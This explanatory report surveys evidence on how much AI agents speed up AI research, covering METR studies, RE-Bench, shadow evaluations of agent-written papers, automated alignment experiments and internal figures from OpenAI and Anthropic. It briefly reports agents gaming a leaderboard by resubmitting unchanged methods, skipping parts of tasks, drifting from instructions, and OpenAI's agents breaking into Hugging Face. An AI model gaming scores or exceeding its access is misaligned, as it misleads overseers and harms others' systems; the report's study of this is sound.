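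Even heavy users ran only a few AI agents at once in early 2026. METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January. The person who saved the most time averaged about 2.3 main agents running at once, or 2.7 including the helpers those agents launched. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 main agents. People saved more time on days when they ran more agents, but METR couldn't tell whether the agents were the cause, or whether the extra work was worth much.

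To estimate the time saved, METR had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of each session, then divided that by the time the person spent. The results ranged from about 1.5x to 13x, which METR treats as soft upper limits on each person's uplift. In its checks, GPT-5's estimates were usually longer than people's, and one person would have skipped about half of the work, measured by estimated time, without AI. Transcripts are also almost useless for finding tasks with no uplift, because people don't give AI tasks they expect it to fail at.

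The trials include tasks that AI does not speed up, but their average results don't show these tasks separately. For example, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI. AI might have shortened every task by 18%, or it might have done 18% of the work instantly and not helped with the rest. Uplift is 1.22 in both cases. In the second case, it would stay at 1.22 even with a faster model or more copies, until AI could do some of the other 82% of the work.

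To distinguish these cases, a trial would need many tasks of each kind, both with and without AI. If METR had divided its 246 tasks evenly into ten kinds, the confidence interval for each kind would have been about three times as wide as for the whole trial, or roughly 60 percentage points in either direction. That is too wide to distinguish tasks on which AI halves the time from tasks on which it has no effect. METR's survey asked how people divide their working time and how much they use AI for each activity, but METR has not yet used the answers to estimate uplift for each activity.

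## Trials of AI agents doing research on their own

Researchers can also test AI agents without human partners by giving them a research problem and comparing their results with those of experts. This doesn't measure uplift directly, because an agent that fails alone may still save a colleague time. But researchers can easily run many attempts at once and read the agents' logs to see where they went wrong.

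### RE-Bench and pooled attempts

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR built RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven research engineering problems, and a program scores every solution.

| Environment | The task |
|---|---|
| Optimise LLM Foundry | Make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its results |
| Optimise a kernel | Write a fast GPU program for a running-total calculation |
| Fix embedding | Repair a language model whose table of word representations is scrambled |
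| Scaling law experiment | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run |
| Restricted architecture | Build a language model that never divides or uses exponentials |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 | Turn GPT-2 into a chatbot with reinforcement learning |
| Scaffolding for Rust | Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming contest problems in the language Rust |

Agents and experts had the same total time for each problem. For longer budgets, METR pooled several attempts and counted only the best score, so 32 hours could mean four eight-hour attempts by experts or 64 half-hour attempts by an agent. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

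These conditions were close to ideal for extra copies, because nobody had to read the failed attempts and an agent's 64 attempts could all run at once. Yet the experts gained more from extra time than the agents did. The agents could find decent solutions very quickly, but many quick attempts didn't produce the best ones.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, which are now long out of date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that the experts could use AI tools, so their scores may be higher than people would reach unaided.

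*PaperBench* (2025) found a similar pattern when one agent worked for longer instead of making more attempts. OpenAI's o1 spent 36 hours trying to replicate machine learning papers. It was ahead of the human participants at first, but they overtook it after 24 hours. According to *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark for computational biology, agents on PaperBench mostly stopped improving after the first hour. On *EXP-Bench*, another early benchmark, older agents scored 20% to 35% on single aspects of an experiment, such as its design, but completed only 0.5% of whole experiments.

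Newer agents have beaten people on several automatically scored problems. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists examples that include speeding up the training of a GPT-2-level model and an Anthropic experiment in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* concludes that automating this kind of research is already practical.

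Agents have also become good at repeating other people's research. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared how well people reproduced the results of published studies with and without an AI agent, and found substantial uplift. In 19 of 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything except two setup steps reserved for the person. For four papers, it fully repaired missing or broken files that people working alone could not.

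All these tasks come with much of the thinking already done, including deciding what would count as an answer, which a researcher with an open question has to do herself. For example, each of the 36 tasks in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gives the agent an objective, a working but deliberately poor solution to improve, a time limit and an automatic verifier.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open questions with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. An agent works on the main question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

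The trials used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other was about building a detector that raises an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to use the model's inner workings and ignore harmless changes in the data.

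Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, a general-purpose program for running agents. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and web access. It could launch helper agents and get reviews of its drafts from another copy of the model and from three outside AI tools.

The agents managed all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed crashed GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Both reviewers thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but firmly rejected the papers.

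| | Personality traits | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Share of model budget spent | Just over a third | About 40% |

Kirgis and colleagues found five recurring failures in the logs. The most basic was poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. The agents tried promising ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data sets and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The detector agent then claimed that no signal from inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

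The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later, and over fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, even though the experiments needed redesigning.

The agents also did not backtrack far enough. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. The agents managed time poorly, as well as money. The one working on personality planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have been enough to get them rejected.

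Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent program, Codex, to see whether the software or the model was at fault. The new agent did better in finding a data set with real changes in it, but its experiments were still too small and it made no novel contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper.

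### What the unspent money shows

The first two agents ran out of useful things to do and each finished with more than $1,700 unspent, even though they could check their balances at any time and Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to spend what was left. A larger budget would probably just have left more unspent. The reviewers mainly criticized the agents' choice of experiments and data and their reasoning from them, and more computing power doesn't fix those problems.

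GPT-5.6 Sol is a less clear case because it ran out of money, and with more it might have run larger experiments. But it had spent most of its budget before scaling up its best idea, so poor judgement contributed to the shortage.

The unspent money doesn't show that extra *copies* would have been useless. A hundred agents might have written a hundred papers, one of which was good. Whether that would help depends on whether p > v/T. Suppose a paper takes a researcher 60 working days (T) and she needs two days to review an agent's version (v). Reviewing then saves her time if more than about 3.3% of the agents' papers (p) are good enough to use.

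Two rejections can't establish that the success chance is that low. If an agent succeeded half the time, it would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, two failures rule out only success chances above about 78%. It would take 89 failures with no successes to lower that limit to about 3.3%.

According to the logs, the same failures appeared in both main runs, in two earlier trial runs and in the repeat with a different model. This suggests that copies would often fail together, but it does not give a value for p.

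The trial also had no human comparison over the same six days. The original authors had months, and their training runs used far more GPU time. The trial shows that the agents fell short of a good conference paper, but a human expert given only six days might have fallen short too. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and could have preferred their own approaches. Several of the study's leaders also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively.

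Even a rejected paper might have saved the two researchers time if they had had it at the start of their project. Both were impressed with the literature reviews, and each agent produced minor findings of interest. Nguyen wrote that the detector agent's failed signals matched his own experience. Reading about those failures earlier might have spared him some experiments. The trial shows that the agents could not do this research alone, but they might still give a researcher some uplift.

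### The same model with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in a trial that let it measure its progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

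Five agents worked on each behaviour at once. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive a score on three to five benchmarks. All five could see the results on a shared leaderboard, and they continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

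(score after training − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 40% to 85% closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method scored zero if any benchmark showed no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

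The agents found methods that worked for all ten behaviours. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with AI safety experience spent up to eight hours each devising a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of them. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%.

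This comparison favours the agents. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, so it benefited from luck. Chen and colleagues accept that it is not a direct contest. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea, or about twenty attempts if they tested their 150 methods at a steady rate over 48 hours. So their advantage came at least partly from being able to try again, which cost about $4 an hour for each agent.

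Chen and colleagues also gave thirty new runs a researcher's idea to start from and compared them with thirty runs that chose their own direction. The human ideas gave the agents no clear uplift, although people had chosen the benchmarks and written the rules.

A quick check of agents' work is useful only if it is hard to pass without doing the real task. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not carry over to others. Some agents also tried to cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance.

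### Whether cheap checking explains the difference

The most obvious explanation for these results is that agents do well when they can easily check their work. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar argument about software engineering (SWE) in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He compares time horizons, where a model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

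In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that time horizons were about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas than on METR's standard tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and thought more than 100 was plausible. For tasks chosen at random inside AI companies, he thought horizons were a third to a half as long as on METR's tasks. Together, his estimates imply that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the easily checked tasks than on the companies' tasks. A model that could do half of a company's three-hour tasks could then do half of the easily checked ones that take a person three to four and a half working weeks. These are one researcher's impressions from a limited number of demonstrations, so the exact factor deserves little weight.

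He attributes the gap to how agents work on such tasks. They write tests, improve the program until it passes, then write more tests. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will almost never complete a hundred in a row without a mistake, but if a test exposes each mistake immediately and the agent can redo the step, it needs about 105 tries to complete all hundred.

The trial by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation, because its agents had some of the same habits. On one of the ten behaviours, 98% of their methods were variations on a single approach. Settling on an approach so early had ruined the two conference papers, but here it did little harm, because the agents could keep improving it. On two other behaviours, Claude Opus 4.8 did change course, switching to a different kind of training when the leaderboard showed that it scored better.

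The difference between the detector project and the work of Chen and colleagues' agents may depend less on whether results can be scored than on whether someone competent has already decided what to measure. The agent in the detector project did score its detectors, which is easy once someone has chosen the data. On a common measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance, its method scored 0.76 on artificial changes in data but only 0.60 on real ones. The agent had no fixed set of good tests and chose poor ones, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents did not have to choose their tests.

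Reviews by other AI models were not an adequate substitute. The models correctly rejected the two papers, but both were bad, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one. A rejection also gave the agents much less guidance than a score that rises when a change helps. Where research has no easy check, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice.

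Agents don't always make much progress, even when their work is easy to check. Greenblatt gave his agents two huge software projects, which he thought would take people 3 to 30 years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work. He also gave them an AI research problem that was just as easy to check, but they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress. Earlier researchers had already improved the solution a great deal, and the agents were bad at finding new ideas and choosing between them, and mostly tried small adjustments.

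### Other explanations

Long tasks are harder than short ones, but length alone can't explain the failures. The conference papers took their authors months, and Greenblatt's software projects were longer still. Length matters much more when mistakes go unnoticed, because an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

Missing context may have contributed to the agents' failures. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, said it missed the point of his own paper, which was partly to create a space of traits that could guide future training. The agent's instructions did not mention this aim. But the agents had access to the published literature, started with sensible ideas and received many of the right criticisms from AI reviewers. They failed to act on what they had, and more context would not necessarily have changed that.

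The agents' instructions and the software that ran them are harder to dismiss as explanations. Before the trial, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators whether better software could prevent a failure. Three said yes and eight said maybe. OpenClaw crashed and lost some of the agents' accumulated context 14 times in the detector project and five times in the other. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report instead that they had found nothing worth publishing. By contrast, Chen and colleagues started every attempt in a fresh session with a file of earlier results, so their agents had less opportunity to lose track of their instructions.

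The repeat with Codex is evidence that OpenClaw wasn't to blame, though Kirgis and colleagues spent less time adapting Codex to the task. Greenblatt's experience suggests that better software can fix skipped work but not poor judgement. When he tried to automate safety research, his agents at first skipped large parts of their tasks. He largely solved this with better prompts and coordination between agents, but their poor judgement then became the biggest obstacle. They could still do straightforward research that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, sometimes by doing a lot of extra work to make up for bad choices.

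Another explanation is that AI companies may have trained their models much more on work with automatic scores, because it is easy to reward a model for passing a test. The agents would then be better at such work even before they checked anything.

Greenblatt thinks easy checks help both in training and while an agent works, but his comparison suggests that they help more while it works. Some tasks have results that a company can check during training but an agent can't easily check itself. If checks helped mainly through training, agents should do nearly as well on these tasks as on those they can check themselves. His impression, which again is not based on measurement, is that they do much worse, closer to how they do on tasks nobody can easily check.

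A more direct test would give several agents the detector question with a fixed collection of real data sets and a score, and give others only the question. If the agents with the score did much better, the lack of a good check would have been holding the model back. If those agents still spent their time on small adjustments, the problem would be a lack of ideas, and adding a check would not be enough to make extra copies useful.

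How much this matters for AI progress depends on how much AI R&D can be scored easily and reliably. Greenblatt thinks that little of it can be at present, since most research needs either expensive experiments or judgement. But he thinks that AI systems vastly better than people at easily checked work might find a different route to rapid progress, such as running huge numbers of small experiments. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team that ran the two-paper trial expect quick gains in areas such as efficiency but doubt that these would lead to explosive progress across AI as a whole.

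## Which research tasks still depend on people

AI companies keep records of the work their staff hand to agents, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing figures from those records. The figures cover ordinary research jobs, most of which have no leaderboard and no outside reviewer. But each company measures itself and uses its own AI models for much of the judging.

### OpenAI's success rates by task

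According to estimates OpenAI published in November 2026, its coding agents, working on their own, completed 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers. The other rates in the table come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

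The last column applies the break-even condition p > v/T to a task that takes a person three hours. If reviewing an attempt takes longer than the time in that column, the agent no longer saves the person time.

| Task | Success rate | Break-even review time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 142 minutes |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 130 minutes |
| Communication | 69% | 124 minutes |
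| Analysis | 58% | 104 minutes |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | 77 minutes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 63 minutes |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | 52 minutes |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% | 45 minutes |

A low success rate doesn't prove that AI gives no uplift, because the time saved also depends on how long each attempt takes to review. Suppose an AI succeeds in 25% of its attempts at inference code that a researcher could write in three hours. If each attempt takes 20 minutes to review, she spends 80 minutes on average before finding one that works, less than half the time she would need to write the code by hand. If each review takes an hour, the average is four hours, and writing the code by hand is faster.

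An agent with a high success rate may still need people to check its work, and may not even save them time. Suppose a researcher needs ten minutes to check on a training run herself, and eight minutes to confirm an agent's check, because she has to open the same graphs and logs. If she redoes the check herself whenever the agent gets it wrong, the agent saves her time on average only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time.

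Agents are more useful for checks that nobody would otherwise make, such as those at four in the morning. But someone still has to answer the alarm. The kind of error in the other 21% of cases also matters, because a false alarm interrupts someone's sleep, while a missed jump in the loss can waste days of computing power. Even a perfect monitor would only have alerted the researcher with the unstable run to the jump sooner, and she would still have had to find the cause, which took her sixteen hours.

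### How OpenAI judged success

In its September report, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long each would take a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. It also describes its November rates as estimates. If it used the same method, those rates have the same weaknesses.

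Leaving out uncertain cases could shift the rates a good deal. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where judging the work takes research skill. A program that crashes has obviously failed, but it may take weeks to find out that an analysis drew the wrong conclusion. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A classifier could also miss such mistakes, which would make the rates too high.

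The September figures also counted tasks as successful when people had helped. In the previous six months, someone had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November rates are for agents working on their own, so the two sets of figures should not be read as one trend.

In the November report, the success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

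Such a change could have a large effect. Suppose researchers delegated only monitoring and inference code, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the total. At the rates in the table, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved at either task. Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI found notable growth between January and August in agents' output on monitoring and technical help, the two tasks with the highest success rates. But researchers also began to delegate longer and higher-level work, which would have lowered the overall rate. Some of the rise in overall success probably does reflect better agents, since OpenAI's models improved over the same months, but these figures can't show how much.

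The records don't measure success at tasks that people keep for themselves. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, so a table of success rates will leave out many of the tasks on which AI is least useful. That fraction doesn't measure how much planning matters, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence.

There is better evidence that researchers now ask people for some kinds of technical help less often. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. Some of this evidence is anecdotal, and an agent's answer, though quicker, may be worse than a colleague's.

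### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI's researchers used an average of 5.7 agent-workdays each per day in October, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by one agent. More than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen.

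People's attention limits how many of these agents are useful. If each agent needs ten minutes of a researcher's time per hour, six agents take up the whole hour and a seventh adds nothing. Someone running sixteen has less than four minutes an hour for each, so either the agents need very little help or some of their work isn't being checked properly.

An agent that needs help can still save time. If a six-hour task takes the researcher half an hour of corrections and an hour of review, it goes four times faster, although she can't leave the agent unsupervised.

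OpenAI asked 101 respondents how much computing power they would trade for coding agents, and the median answer was 30%. It also asked what share of their team's staff they would give up for three months of agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team of ten would give up four people, then six people with agents are worth roughly ten without, which is a parallel uplift of about 1.67. Under the square-root rule in the AI Futures Model, that is equivalent to everyone working about 1.29 times faster.

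The answer about computing power leads to a similar figure. In Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30% less computing power works at

0.7^0.45 = 0.85

of its old speed. To make up for that, the agents would have to give a serial uplift of about 1.34. The agreement is encouraging, but the exponents in both calculations are guesses, and so are people's answers about a trade nobody will make. Staff who have reorganised their work around agents may also want to keep them partly because changing back would be disruptive.

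Infobae reports that in another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This suggests that the newest model is very useful for engineering. The poll is weaker evidence about how well the model chooses research directions, because few researchers would have asked that engineer to choose them.

### Anthropic's automation index

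Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, not how often it succeeds. It uses a scale from Epoch AI with six levels, AL0 to AL5. The table combines the definitions and shares in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

| Level | Who does the work | Share in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | People, with AI assisting at most | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts under close human direction | Over 64% |
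| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of the task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, tests a solution and deploys it | None |

In February, the share of work that Claude led was below 1%.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader assigned the ratings.

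A second copy of Claude is not an independent judge. Iyengar found that even different AI judges often accept the same wrong answers. Written records may also make AI's contribution look too large, because an agent leaves a full transcript, while a researcher who spends a morning deciding what to ask it may leave one line. The tasks come from July 2026, so they probably include some that people took on only because AI had made them quick.

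Even if the ratings are right, the index doesn't measure uplift. A task can reach AL3 without getting any faster, because AI can write a good deal of the code and still slow people down, as it did in METR's first trial. At AL4, a person still supervises, which could take anywhere from a minute to most of the day.

If the shares reflect how long the work used to take people, Amdahl's law can give some limits. If AI did the 26% instantly, supervising it took no time, and the other work went no faster, the uplift would be 1/0.74, or 1.35. That is close to the figure from OpenAI's survey, though with numbers this rough the match may be chance. If AI instead did everything at AL3 or above instantly and gave no uplift on the rest, the work as a whole would go at least ten times faster. The index is compatible with any uplift between these two, and with less than 1.35 if supervision is slow.

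Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at a time in August, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Progress can speed up a great deal before Claude reaches that point. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports a METR estimate that capabilities at the company are advancing about twice as fast as before.

### Running experiments and designing them

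In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers how they expected AI to take over AI research. Seventeen gave roughly the same answer, that AI would first become very good at programming, then work more independently, and eventually make scientific discoveries. Field and colleagues describe a collaborative stage between an early stage of faster research and full automation, in which AI handles parts of a project while people still set the overall direction. In four interviews, participants described AI progressing from programming tasks of one or two hours to research projects of more than forty hours.

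The 25 participants were not typical researchers. Most of the 182 people invited did not take part. Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (AI that improves its own successors), and ten came through other participants or professional contacts. One participant thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost good at AI research.

OpenAI's success rates fit this path only loosely. Three of the four lowest are for building software and environments, while the rates for communication and analysis are much higher. This may be because researchers delegate harder tasks in software than in other areas, or because software failures are easier to see. Agents may also really be better at analysis, but the rates alone don't establish that.

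A small Chinese team's experience is closer to what the interviewees expected. *ZGCM-1* (2026), from Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes training an open model with about seven billion parameters. The researchers used groups of agents to run the computing cluster, prepare data and carry out quick diagnostic tests. The agents shared a library of tested scripts, workflows and notes on earlier debugging, which gave them some of the context that agents often lack.

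Nine core contributors rated the agents' work as more independent on experiments, monitoring and deployment than on designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms, which depended more on human judgement and direction.

The team compared six designs for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. They trained each version on ten billion tokens and measured its error and speed. They chose the fastest, which processed 9,566 tokens per second on each chip with the same error as the standard design, over a slower one with slightly lower error. Training and measuring six versions is a well-defined job that a competent agent could do from a short briefing. But someone has to decide beforehand which six are worth comparing, and afterward whether a small gain in accuracy is worth the lost speed.

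These ratings come from nine people assessing a workflow they built themselves, for a model much smaller than the leading ones. They rated how independently the AI worked, not how much time it saved. An agent that needs constant direction on architecture may still save its users hours, so a low rating shows that people stayed involved but doesn't rule out uplift.

### Who has the ideas, and who judges them

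OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central to GPT-6 Astra, released in September, though AI had helped carry them out. Infobae reports that for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

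Credit for ideas is an imperfect measure of uplift. A researcher might have all the ideas herself but use agents to test each in one day instead of several, a speedup that TechRadar reports for experimental tools at OpenAI. She would get more out of her ideas even though AI contributed none. But one brilliant suggestion from an agent may not be worth the time she spends reading hundreds of poor ones.

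This is one reason some researchers consider judging ideas a scarcer skill than producing them. In the earlier example, a company with 200 ideas and enough chips to test ten gained nothing from more ideas, but could have doubled its progress by choosing better ones. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They complained that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone runs it at larger scale.

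This advantage may not last. One pre-training researcher said he was better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that he would stay better for long. *TasteVal* and P-Zero's preliminary results also suggest that AI is catching up at choosing experiments, at least when the right answer is known. Researchers' opinions of their own judgement are weak evidence in any case, since the developers METR studied misjudged even their own speed.

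### The evidence task by task

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* discusses CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. The model receives the code and data behind a paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

The second task is reviewing code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Anthropic called this an example of Amdahl's law.

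The table puts the tasks into three groups. "Little human input" means that AI does most of the work without help. "Human input at some steps" means that people still have to direct or correct it. "No demonstrated uplift" means that nobody has yet shown a gain from using AI.

| Task | Evidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing published results | AI has saturated CORE-Bench | Little human input |
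| Improving a model against a fixed score | Agents beat researchers' untested ideas in the trial by Chen and colleagues | Little human input, once people have chosen the score |
| Answering technical questions | High success rate and fewer requests for human help at OpenAI | Little human input |
| Monitoring training runs | OpenAI's highest success rate; higher autonomy ratings in *ZGCM-1* | Little human input, but someone has to respond |
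| Analysing results | Agents succeed alone at just over half of tasks at OpenAI | Human input at some steps |
| Launching training runs | Agents succeed alone at about a third of tasks at OpenAI | Human input at some steps |
| Writing infrastructure and inference code | Agents fail alone at most tasks at OpenAI, but review may be quick | Human input at some steps |
| Reviewing AI-written code | People set the pace at Anthropic | Human input at some steps |
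| Designing architectures and algorithms | Lower autonomy ratings in *ZGCM-1*; Codex helped with some ideas at OpenAI | Human input at some steps |
| Answering an open research question | Reviewers rejected both papers in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues | No demonstrated uplift |
| Setting research priorities | People do this at OpenAI, and agents write little about planning | No demonstrated uplift |
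| Deciding whether to scale, pause or deploy a model | People do this at OpenAI | No demonstrated uplift |

The boundaries between the groups are rough. OpenAI's agents launch training runs badly, but the *ZGCM-1* team gave experiments a higher rating for autonomy. A small team with one cluster and a library of tested scripts may have work that is easier to automate. AI also isn't known to be useless for the tasks in the last group. Even the two rejected papers might have saved the original researchers some work. There is hardly any evidence either way on setting priorities, because researchers rarely hand that task to AI and nobody has compared their choices with and without it.

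A company may also keep people in charge of a task for reasons other than competence. OpenAI says people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems, and it might want to keep it that way even if an AI made better decisions. AI could still help with these decisions by finding a fault in a safety test or checking a forecast, so a rule that a person must decide doesn't mean AI gives no uplift.

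The number of people working on a task is no better a guide to whether it still depends on them. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% from January to September through hiring and transfers, and it grew faster after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI wanted more of this work done, so it would have had reason to move people into it even if agents were doubling each person's output.

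## What company-wide output and pace of progress show

Anyone with access to a company's data can measure how much code its staff merge, how many products they release, or how quickly their models improve, without judging thousands of separate tasks. It is much harder to tell from these company-wide totals which tasks AI made a difference on.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had stayed constant for the company's first four years and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. Anthropic called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

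### From eight times the code to twice the research

In his July 2026 note for METR, Kwa tried to work out what researcher uplift the eightfold figure implies. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and that AI helps with nothing else. He also needed a rule for how code and other work, such as thinking and writing, combine into research. Under the simplest rule, which economists call Cobb-Douglas,

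researcher uplift = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding)

Eight times the code and half the time give √8, or 2.83.

That is more than Amdahl's law allows. If half the work gets no uplift, the law limits the gain to a factor of 2, because under it, code and other work are useless without each other, like left and right shoes in Kwa's comparison. Under Cobb-Douglas, plentiful code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. For example, a researcher who can build ten experiments in a morning needn't think as hard about which one to build.

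Nobody knows how far code can really replace other research work, so Kwa recalculated the uplift for a range of elasticities of substitution.

| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
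| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The last column hardly changes. When code is a poor substitute, researchers who code faster shift their time to other work, so they can produce eight times the code only if coding has become extremely fast. When it is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup explains the same output. For elasticities near 1, Kwa shows that the logarithm of uplift changes by about

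β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

where β is the share of time spent coding before AI, M is the increase in code and σ is the elasticity. The expression in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and 8 happens to be close to that.

The eightfold rise in code output also counts against the view that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it did, even instant coding could only double code output, because researchers would have only twice as much time for the other work. Kwa thinks Anthropic's staff plausibly code less than 23 times as fast as before and still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which implies an elasticity of at least 0.5. Tasks without uplift would then hold researchers back less than Amdahl's law suggests.

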